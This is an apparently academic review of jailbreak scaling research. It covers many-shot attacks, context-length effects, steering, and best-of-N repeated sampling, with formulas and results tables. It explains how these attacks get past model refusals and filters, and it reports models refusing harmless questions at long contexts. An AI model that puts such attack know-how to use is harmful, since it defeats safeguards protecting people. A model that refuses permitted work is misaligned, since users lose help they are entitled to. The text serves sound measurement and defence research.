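Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, argue that these attacks can be made less effective. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of normal conversations and attacks that ended in a proper answer. They also tested a filter that removes the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented markers.

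On prompts meant to draw insults, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 per doubling of the number of examples to 0.001, which is nearly flat. With 48 examples, the original model answered acceptably in 3% or 4% of cases, depending on which AI model judged the answers, and the fine-tuned model did so in at least 97%. On one set of harmful questions, however, the slope was still −0.013 with the filter and fine-tuning combined. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would begin to work on those questions at about 256 examples, which would need about four times the context the model had in their tests.

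Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the disagreement with the 2024 results to the invented markers in their training data. The difference in attack lengths between the two studies may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, which tested whether the defence carried over to longer attacks than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 65 examples and tested with up to 48. Their flat slopes show that fine-tuning can suppress the effect within the lengths it covers, at least on one small model, but not whether it does so beyond those lengths.

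There is also evidence that ordinary safety training mostly lowers a model's initial tendency to give harmful answers. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. They fitted a curve that separates the prior, which is the weight on harmful answers before any examples, from the model's ability to learn such answers from examples. Training had lowered the prior, but enough examples still overcame it. In tiny models trained on artificial data, the amount of fine-tuning needed to suppress an unwanted pattern grew with model size. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may spend too little computing power on safety training, compared with the original training, to change more than the prior.

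### Examples as evidence

The idea of a prior comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Suppose a model's answers depend on which of two characters' text it is continuing, one with a harmful trait ($c$) and one without it ($c'$). Each harmful example in the prompt is evidence for $c$. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formula for the failure rate. The paper calls the probability of $c$ the model's "belief", but the formula doesn't depend on the model having beliefs.

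The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 0.25% has log-odds of about −6. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid \text{examples})}{P(c' \mid \text{examples})} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(\text{examples} \mid c)}{P(\text{examples} \mid c')}$$

Zhang and colleagues assume in their Bayesian model that every example counts equally, so the last term grows in proportion to the number of examples. Their measurements fit this only loosely. Converted to log-odds, the GPT-5.4 figures in the table above rise by 1.2 over the first four examples, 0.3 over the next four and 0.5 over the last four. On Gemini, the first four examples also changed the log-odds more than the other eight combined.

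Bigelow and colleagues let later examples count for less. Starting from the power law of 2024, they take the evidence from the $n$th example to be $An^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is less than 1. Adding this up over $N$ examples gives approximately

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an attacker has to quadruple the examples to double the evidence. The full formula is

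$$\text{log-odds of the harmful behavior} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds with no examples, which safety training lowers, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. The term $am$ is the effect of steering, which acts on the model's internals, and is zero without steering. A larger $\alpha$ means that later examples add less, whereas in the 2024 law it means that the attack gains strength faster.

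Bigelow and colleagues define the crossover, $N^*$, as the number of examples at which the harmful behavior becomes as likely as not. The log-odds are zero at that point, so $\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = -(am+b)$, and therefore

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In an invented example with $m = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the log-odds are $b + \sqrt{N}$. The table compares a model with $b = -6$ to the same model after extra safety training lowers $b$ to $-9$.

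| Harmful examples | Failure rate, $b=-6$ | Failure rate, $b=-9$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 36 | 50% | 5% |
| 81 | 95% | 50% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 95% |

The extra training moves the crossover from 36 examples to 81. Someone who tested both models with 36 examples would find a tenfold improvement, but the second model fails just as reliably once the attacker adds enough examples. Making later examples less persuasive changes the exponent instead of the intercept, and moves the crossover much further. If $b$ stays at −6 and $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the crossover moves from 36 examples to 1,296. As long as $\gamma$ is positive and $\alpha$ is below 1, no finite $b$ can prevent a crossover.

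### Pushing on the model from inside

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To steer a model, researchers average its activations over prompts paired with answers that show some trait, subtract the average for answers that don't, and use the difference as a direction. They then multiply that direction by a number, $m$, and add the result to the activations as the model runs. A positive $m$ pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative $m$ pushes it away. People can apply this kind of pressure if they can run the model on their own computer, but not if they can only send it text.

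In the formula, steering shifts the log-odds by $am$ whatever the prompt contains. If $a$ is 1 in the invented example, steering at $m = 2$ lowers the crossover from 36 examples to 16. Steering at $m = -3$ raises it to 81, the same as the extra safety training did. The effect on the failure rate depends on how close the model already is to its crossover, so two pressures that each look harmless alone can cause frequent failure together. Steering at $m = 2$ raises the failure rate from 0.25% to 1.8% with no examples, and from 27% to 73% with 25 examples.

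Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that examples and steering act on the same thing inside the model. They recorded the activations for one harmful question as they placed more harmful examples in front of it. In two small models, the activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful questions to the region typical of harmless ones, and had crossed over by 16 examples. They explain this by proposing that the examples act like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning. But the formula they derive for this averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it doesn't by itself explain why more examples should move the model further.

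Steering follows the formula only within a limited range. In the tests by Bigelow and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the S-shaped response held at steering strengths between about −3 and 3 for three malevolent personality traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two kinds of nihilism. Under much stronger steering, the share of answers that matched the trait moved towards 50%, even in prompts with many examples. Random answers would also score 50%, because half of the statements called for a yes and half for a no. A tester who kept increasing the steering would therefore see failures rise and then fall, but the fall would happen because the model had stopped working properly, not because it had become safer.

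### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions, with 0 to 128 examples at a range of steering strengths. For each trait, they fitted four numbers ($a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$) to 725 average probabilities. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

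The results were similar on three other models. Correlations for the probabilities were 0.98 on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.97 on Google's Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 on Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the traits after only a few examples. The correlation for the crossover predictions was somewhat lower on Qwen, at 0.91. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, another small model.

These correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because many of the measured probabilities are near 0 or 1, and a formula that puts the jump in roughly the right place will match most of them. The researchers also held out steering strengths rather than long prompts when fitting the formula, so they did not test whether results from 10 examples can predict what happens at 100. The formula describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so an attacker who picks an unusually persuasive set, or tries several, may succeed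 well before the average crossover.

### Why the curve looks like a threshold

The 2024 power law and the S-curve of Bigelow and colleagues describe the same process, but the power law shows the logarithm of a probability and the S-curve shows the probability itself.

The two formulas differ. In the invented example with $b = -6$, the negative log-probability is 5.0 at 1 example, 2.1 at 16, 0.7 at 36 and 0.05 at 81. On log-log axes those points bend downwards, whereas the power law with $K = 0$ gives a straight line. Such curves are hard to distinguish with existing data. Arora and colleagues fitted a power law, a variant of it, a logistic S-curve and their own Bayesian curve to seven models, and the average errors all fell between 16.0% and 16.8% of the mean value. They therefore don't claim to have shown that language models follow Bayes' rule.

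The apparent threshold on any of these curves does not require a sudden change inside the model. In the invented case, the first harmful example adds 1 to the log-odds of failure but raises the failure rate by less than half a percentage point, while the 36th adds only 0.08 to the log-odds but raises the rate by about two percentage points.

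## The length of the context

Every example in a many-shot attack also makes the prompt longer, so some of the rise in failures in the 2024 tests could have come from the added length instead of the harmful examples. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the length fixed and changing the text, or by lengthening the prompt with filler text that doesn't contain the request.

### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

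*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The researchers used 50 harmful requests that models had refused in a short, ordinary prompt. They ran each test five times, shuffling the examples in the prompt each time. Each prompt opened with one of three instructions: an ordinary request to be helpful, a role-play in which the safety rules were suspended, or a widely shared jailbreak.

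Harmful examples had almost no effect with the ordinary instruction until the prompt was nearly full. Qwen2.5 7B failed on at most 2% of requests with up to 128 examples, 10% with 256, and 92% with 512, which filled the context. Llama 3.1 70B's failure rate rose from 4% with 256 examples to 78% with 512.

The role-play instruction produced a different curve. Llama 3.1 70B failed on 3% of requests with no examples and on 49% with two (about 500 tokens). The rate then fell to zero at 16 examples (about 4,000 tokens), stayed below 5% up to 256 examples, and jumped to 85% at 512 examples. In several models, but not all, Kim and colleagues found that the failure rate rose at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again at much longer contexts. Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate peaked at 10% and did not rise again.

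They then replaced the harmful examples with other text, keeping the role-play instruction. The table gives the failure rates for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Filler | About 8,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Varied harmful exchanges | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 21% | 5% | 79% |
| Varied harmless exchanges | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 68% | 32% | 85% |
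| Meaningless exchanges | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Published essays | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 56% | 28% | 95% |

An attacker doesn't need harmful examples to break this model. Kim and colleagues also conclude that length is the main factor, but their numbers don't fit that conclusion well. At 128,000 tokens, the failure rate ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the filler. On Qwen2.5 7B, it ranged from 4% with one harmful exchange repeated to 87% with varied harmful exchanges. The two kinds of meaningless filler reached only 10% and 18%. All of these prompts also contained the role-play instruction, so none of them tests length alone.

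The number of examples also mattered, except when the context was full. At about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B failed on 6% of requests with 8 long harmful examples, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones. With a full context, it failed on 80% to 88% of requests whether the prompt held 128 long examples or 2,048 short ones.

The late jump is hard to interpret because GPT-4o judged the answers, and its instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. GPT-4o might therefore have counted it as a failure when a model stopped refusing and produced nonsense at the limit of its context. GPT-4o had scored 96% in an accuracy check, but that check used samples from existing datasets, not answers to very long prompts.

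### Why the many-shot curve looked smooth

Anil and colleagues found a steady power law in 2024, with no dip. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since they tracked the log-probability of a harmful answer, while Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues saw the negative log-probability fall steadily while the success rate stayed near zero. This can happen because one exact harmful answer can become much more likely while refusal remains the most likely reply. But the measure can't explain all of the difference, because Anil and colleagues also counted harmful answers from Claude 2.0 and found that they became more common.

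The models differed as well. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples worked better than harmless ones on the 8B version before its chatbot training, as the 2024 results would predict, but that harmless examples worked better on the finished model.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may also matter. They took theirs from public datasets, which may have been in a model's training data, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. Kim and colleagues' own data provide some evidence against this explanation. For sets of examples on single topics, such as crime or privacy, they had an uncensored model write some of the answers, and the rate for Llama 3.1 70B still dipped before its late jump. But the questions were still public, so the test doesn't fully rule out an effect from training data.

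The opening instruction probably explains more of the dip than any of these factors. The early peak was mostly absent with the ordinary instruction. With the shared jailbreak, Qwen2.5 7B failed on 97% of requests before any examples were added, on none with 64 examples, and on 97% again with 512. The examples seem to have weakened the attacker's instruction at first, perhaps because it became a smaller part of the prompt.

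### How filler competes for attention

A language model uses weights, called attention, to decide how much each earlier token affects the next one. The weights add up to one, so anything that gains attention takes it from something else. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share left for the relevant text as

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the score the model gives the relevant text and $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. As an invented example, suppose the relevant text is a single token with a score of 10. A thousand unrelated tokens with scores of 0 leave it with 96% of the attention, but just ten similar tokens with scores of 9 cut its share to 21%. Unrelated text can have the same effect if there is enough of it: 100,000 tokens with scores of 0 leave 18%.

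Liu tested small models on finding a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B got at least 96% right. When the filler was replaced with similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. When they used filler to stretch exam questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when they hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the relevant text just as far from the question.

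Liu disputes the hidden-filler test. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on the code task by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Liu argues that this happens because hiding text leaves a gap unlike anything in the model's training. But Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. Neutral filler may therefore do little harm when a model only has to look something up, and more when it has to reason.

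The same competition affects safety filters, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed a harmful passage in increasing amounts of Wikipedia text and measured how often 15 filter setups caught it. Detection fell from 76% at 250 words to 25% at 32,000. When the researchers repeated the harmful passage to fill the whole text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, but length itself also had some effect. Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one improved detection.

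Zhang and colleagues tested how the share of harmful text affects an attack's success on newer chatbots, using short prompts that always held eight examples. On GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 12% of the time when two of the eight were harmful, about the same as with no examples. The rate rose to 29% when four were harmful and 36% when all eight were. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 17% with two harmful examples to 40% with eight. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that filler related to the request weakened safety more than unrelated filler did, which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' view that content matters little.

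### When a refusal isn't a sign of safety

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless versions of multi-step tasks and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions. They chose easy tasks with detailed instructions so that any drop in performance would come mainly from the padding.

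The effect of random padding on refusals of harmful tasks varied by model. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell sharply from about 80%, though the paper gives its final rate as about 10% in one place and about half the starting rate in another. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths, then more near its context limit.

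The two agents whose refusal rates changed most also became much worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast has a nominal context window of 2 million tokens, but its performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model may refuse because it can no longer follow the task. At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000, even though its performance was still getting worse.

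*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) provides direct evidence of such refusals in newer models. Eliav gave models a long encyclopedia of an invented world and asked harmless questions that contained a false detail, such as the wrong diameter for a star. The models should have corrected the false detail. The table shows how often they declined to answer instead.

| Context (tokens) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
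|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 16,000 | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| 64,000 | 70% | 32% | 0% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 22% | 4% |
| 256,000 | Not tested | 58% | 35% |
| 512,000 | Not tested | 79% | 25% |

None of these refusals prevented any harm. The same change could have looked like a large improvement on a safety test that counted only refusals and had no harmless questions for comparison.

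A loss of ability can also hide a loss of safety. Suppose an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of those it attempts, so it does harm in 18% of cases. If padding cuts its refusals to 40% and its completion rate to 10%, it does harm in only 6% of cases, even though it attempts three times as many harmful tasks. The rate of harm would rise again if the developer improved the agent's handling of long text without restoring its refusals.

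### Different curves for different models

As the context gets longer, the failure rate often falls as well as rises, in a pattern that depends on the model. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests with no filler, then with 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from books. When the request was stated openly, the average failure rate was 0% without filler, 4% at 16,000 tokens and 5% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never failed, while Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate rose from 0% to 28% and then 45%.

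Some of the low rates may again reflect lost ability. Fu and colleagues counted a failure only when the judge decided the answer fully met the harmful request, so a model that overlooked the request passed. To check for lost ability, they gave matching harmless requests to GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It carried out 95% of them without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

The models failed much more often when they had to infer the harmful request from scattered hints, and the curves took different shapes.

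| Model | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 56% | 36% | 40% |

Claude's failure rate rose with each increase in length, GPT-5.2's rose and then partly fell back, and Qwen's was highest with no filler. With only three lengths, the tests can't show where any of these trends changes, or whether a late jump like the one in Llama 3.1 70B occurs beyond 64,000 tokens.

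## The number of attempts

In repeated sampling, an attacker sends many slight variants of one request, each in a new conversation, and needs only one of them to work. The attack success rate after $N$ attempts is therefore a cumulative rate, the share of requests for which at least one of those attempts worked.

### Ten thousand tries at one request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests. Each variant had random changes to its letters and capitalisation but stayed readable. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked the ones it flagged as harmful.

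Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in its original wording. The attack got harmful answers to 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it got harmful answers to 89% within 10,000 attempts. The attack was less effective when requests were presented as images, succeeding on 56% of them within 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text.

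The small changes worked better than repetition alone. With 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o, the variants got harmful answers to 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for sending the original wording 500 times. But when Hughes and colleagues resent a successful variant, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

Across many models, the success rate roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

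where ASR is the attack success rate, $a$ sets the height of the curve and $b$ sets how fast it falls. This looks like the many-shot law but measures something else. The many-shot law describes how likely a model is to give one particular answer, while this one describes how many requests have failed at least once. When the success rate is high, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken (at 90%, it is 0.105). In that range the unbroken share itself falls as a power of $N$. If $b$ is 0.3, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve it.

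The exponent $b$ was similar for many of the models, while $a$ varied much more. Hughes and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

Combining repeated sampling with other kinds of pressure can also reduce the number of attempts needed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching a 74% success rate took about 6,000 attempts with the variants alone, but 274 when the prompt also contained many harmful examples.

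### Why the average falls more slowly than its parts

If a request has the same chance $p$ of success on every independent attempt, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$. This falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by $1-p$. A power law falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the 2024 data and found that individual requests followed the exponential, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

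The reason is that some requests are far harder to break than others. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard requests, with attack success chances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per attempt. The table shows the share of each group still unbroken.

| Attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard | All requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
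| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.0015% |

The attacker breaks nearly all the easy requests within 100 attempts, and after that the average depends on the medium and hard ones. By 1,000 attempts, only hard requests remain unbroken. The average falls slowly because the attacker keeps running out of easier requests.

More generally, after $N$ attempts the attacker has broken nearly every request whose success chance is well above $1/N$ and almost none whose chance is well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with a success chance below $1/N$. If the share of requests with a success chance below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the unbroken share falls in proportion to $N^{-b}$.

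Schaeffer and colleagues proved a precise version. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success chances across requests. If it behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero, then for large $N$

$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is just a constant once $b$ is fixed. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: the average follows a power law only if the success chances have this form near zero. The exponent therefore depends on which requests the testers chose as well as on the model.

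This explains an exception in the 2024 results, where the share of unbroken requests on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the test set had no group of very hard requests to slow the average decline.

The invented test set also lacks such a group, so its unbroken share falls sharply at high attempt counts. Going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts the share to a little over half its previous value, and going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it to under a third. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 8,000. Adding a group of very hard requests, equal in size to each existing group and with a success chance of 0.0001 per attempt, raises the unbroken share after 10,000 attempts from 0.0015% to 9.2%, although the model responds to the original requests exactly as before.

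### Three accounts of the hardest requests

Researchers broadly agree that the average curve comes from a mixture of easy and hard requests. They disagree about how many requests have a near-zero chance of success, and that number determines the shape of the curve after thousands of attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Near zero its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, which is exactly the condition for a power law with exponent $\alpha$:

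$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

A tester who has measured the success rate at a small number of attempts, $n$, can use that measurement in place of the constant:

$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\left(1-\text{ASR}(n)\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 100 attempts break 40% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% at 1,000 attempts and about 90% at 10,000. In their tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method, but 1.25 in their introduction.

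Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when they sent harmful requests on their own, but not always when they inserted hostile text designed to weaken refusals. They call this prompt injection, though here the person making the request also supplies the hostile text. With a strong injection, the unbroken share fell as

$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx C N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

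The power law matters most at first, and the exponential dominates once $N$ is well above $1/\mu$. The value of $\mu$ depends on the best-protected requests. If some requests have success chances arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and the power law continues. If even the hardest request has some chance of success, $\mu$ is roughly equal to that chance. If that chance were 1%, less than 0.005% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

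Halder and colleagues use a spin glass, a physics model of disordered magnets, to explain how such a minimum could arise. The parts of a spin glass pull on one another in conflicting ways, so it can settle into many stable arrangements. In their version, each arrangement is a possible answer, and similar answers form clusters, some of which count as unsafe. Weak hostile text makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely but leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe. Strong hostile text gives every prompt some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. In their experiments, Llama 3.2 3B departed from the power law under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to it.

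Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the constant exponent and this reading of the exponential end. Biroli's model borrows from chemistry, where a reaction happens only if molecules get over an energy barrier. The chance that a given variant of a request produces a harmful answer is

$$p = e^{-(A+h/T)}$$

with a maximum of 1. $A$ is a fixed barrier for the request, $h$ is an extra barrier that changes from variant to variant, and $T$ is the temperature, the setting for how randomly the model picks tokens. Averaging over variants gives each request an effective barrier $E$ and a success chance of $e^{-E}$ per attempt.

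Biroli finds that the effective barriers roughly follow a bell curve, which means that the success chances roughly follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution has fewer extremely small values than any power law would require. The unbroken share therefore falls more and more steeply on log-log axes as the number of attempts grows, and the exponent keeps rising without settling at one value.

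To test this, Biroli attacked small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 variants of each. Most of the variants came from adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, but changing letters in the text gave the same general pattern. The exponent, measured as the slope of the log-log curve at each point, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

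After that, the curve turned exponential and the measured exponent rose to about 100. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once the attacker has almost certainly broken all but the hardest of the 400 requests, the average depends on that request alone, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests, the curves for smaller subsets turned exponential earlier.

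The barrier model also forecast better than the Beta method in these tests. Fitted to at most 100 variants per request, it predicted the unbroken share up to 10,000 variants and was typically off by a factor of 1.2 on both the smaller and the larger model. The Beta method was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one.

These errors are compatible with the good forecasts that Feng and colleagues reported. If the Beta method predicts that 2% of requests will remain unbroken and the true figure is 1%, its forecast of unbroken requests is double the true number, but its forecast of the success rate is off by only one percentage point. The choice of statistical model therefore matters little for the success rate but a lot for the number of attempts needed to break the last few requests. If Biroli is right, assuming a constant exponent makes an AI model look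 safer at high pressure than it is. This may also be why the 2024 forecasts were too low for the AI models with the highest success rates.

In Biroli's model, uneven protection can work better than even protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success on every request to one AI system, while on another it has a 10% chance on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 10 attempts per request, 90% of requests remain unbroken on the evenly protected system, compared with 67% on the other. After 1,000 attempts, almost none remain unbroken on the evenly protected system, compared with 18% on the other. A developer should prefer uneven protection only if the better-protected half contains the more dangerous requests.

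### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Biroli's explanation could account for much of what Halder and colleagues saw. Strong hostile text raises the success chance on every request, including the hardest in the test set. The curve for a finite test set would then become exponential after fewer attempts, whether or not harder requests exist outside the set. On a stronger model, the hardest requests would withstand more attempts, so the curve might still look like a power law when the test stopped. But Biroli didn't use the same kind of hostile text, so he hasn't ruled out that a strong attack creates a real minimum success chance.

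The best test would be to repeat the strong attack on larger and larger sets of requests from the same source. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, the exponential end should settle at a fixed number of attempts as the set grows. If the exponential end comes from the hardest request in a finite set, it should keep moving to higher numbers of attempts.

Distinguishing the Beta account from the barrier account requires a different measurement, the slope of the log-log curve over several factors of ten in the number of attempts, before the hardest request dominates the curve. The slope becomes constant after the first few dozen attempts in the Beta account but keeps rising in the barrier account. A short test can't show this difference, because requests with very different chances of success give almost the same results. In 100 attempts, a request with a 0.1% chance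 of success per attempt has a 90% chance of never succeeding, and one with a 0.01% chance has a 99% chance of never succeeding. A forecast from a short test therefore depends largely on the distribution that the researchers assumed.

As another check, Biroli fitted both accounts to a random half of the requests, using stricter grading, and then predicted the results for the other half. The barrier model predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of 1.2, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. This favours the rising exponent, but the result may not hold for large commercial models because Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

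### When the weaker attack overtakes

The number of attempts can determine which attack is stronger, as it did for TAP and Best-of-N. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with an attack called ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with one attempt but a higher rate with fifteen.

For example, suppose a specialised attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while a broad attack has a 5% chance of working on any request at each attempt. After one attempt, the specialised attack leads by 30% to 5%. The broad attack overtakes it at the seventh attempt and leads by 54% to 30% at the fifteenth. Repetition helps the broad attack because each attempt is another chance to succeed on any request, while the specialised attack's result on a given request never changes.

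Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed how many answers each could collect. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, an attack that rewrites the request beat DeepInception, which sets the request inside a fictional story, by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, and DeepInception only one. When both could collect five, DeepInception led by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

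The ranking of defences can also reverse depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per request. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on Gemma 2 9B with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, a defence in which the model checks a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate safety filter stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests protected by SAGE and 10 protected by the filter. The roughly 20 attempts that SAGE let through were spread over 12 requests, while the roughly 440 that the filter let through were concentrated on 10. An average over attempts would make SAGE look about twenty times safer, but an attacker who needs only one success per request would see little difference.

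### Errors that multiply with the attempts

An automated judge sometimes marks a harmless answer as harmful, and these errors add up over many attempts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, and on almost all of them after 10,000.

Such errors change the curve's shape as well as its height. They give every request a minimum apparent chance of success on each attempt, so the measured share of unbroken requests eventually falls exponentially even if the model never gives a harmful answer. They are therefore another possible cause of an exponential end, which researchers could check by having people read the supposed successes on the hardest requests.

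False positives can be very common. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and counted the best of four answers. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by an AI judge that also considered content. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the three models, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

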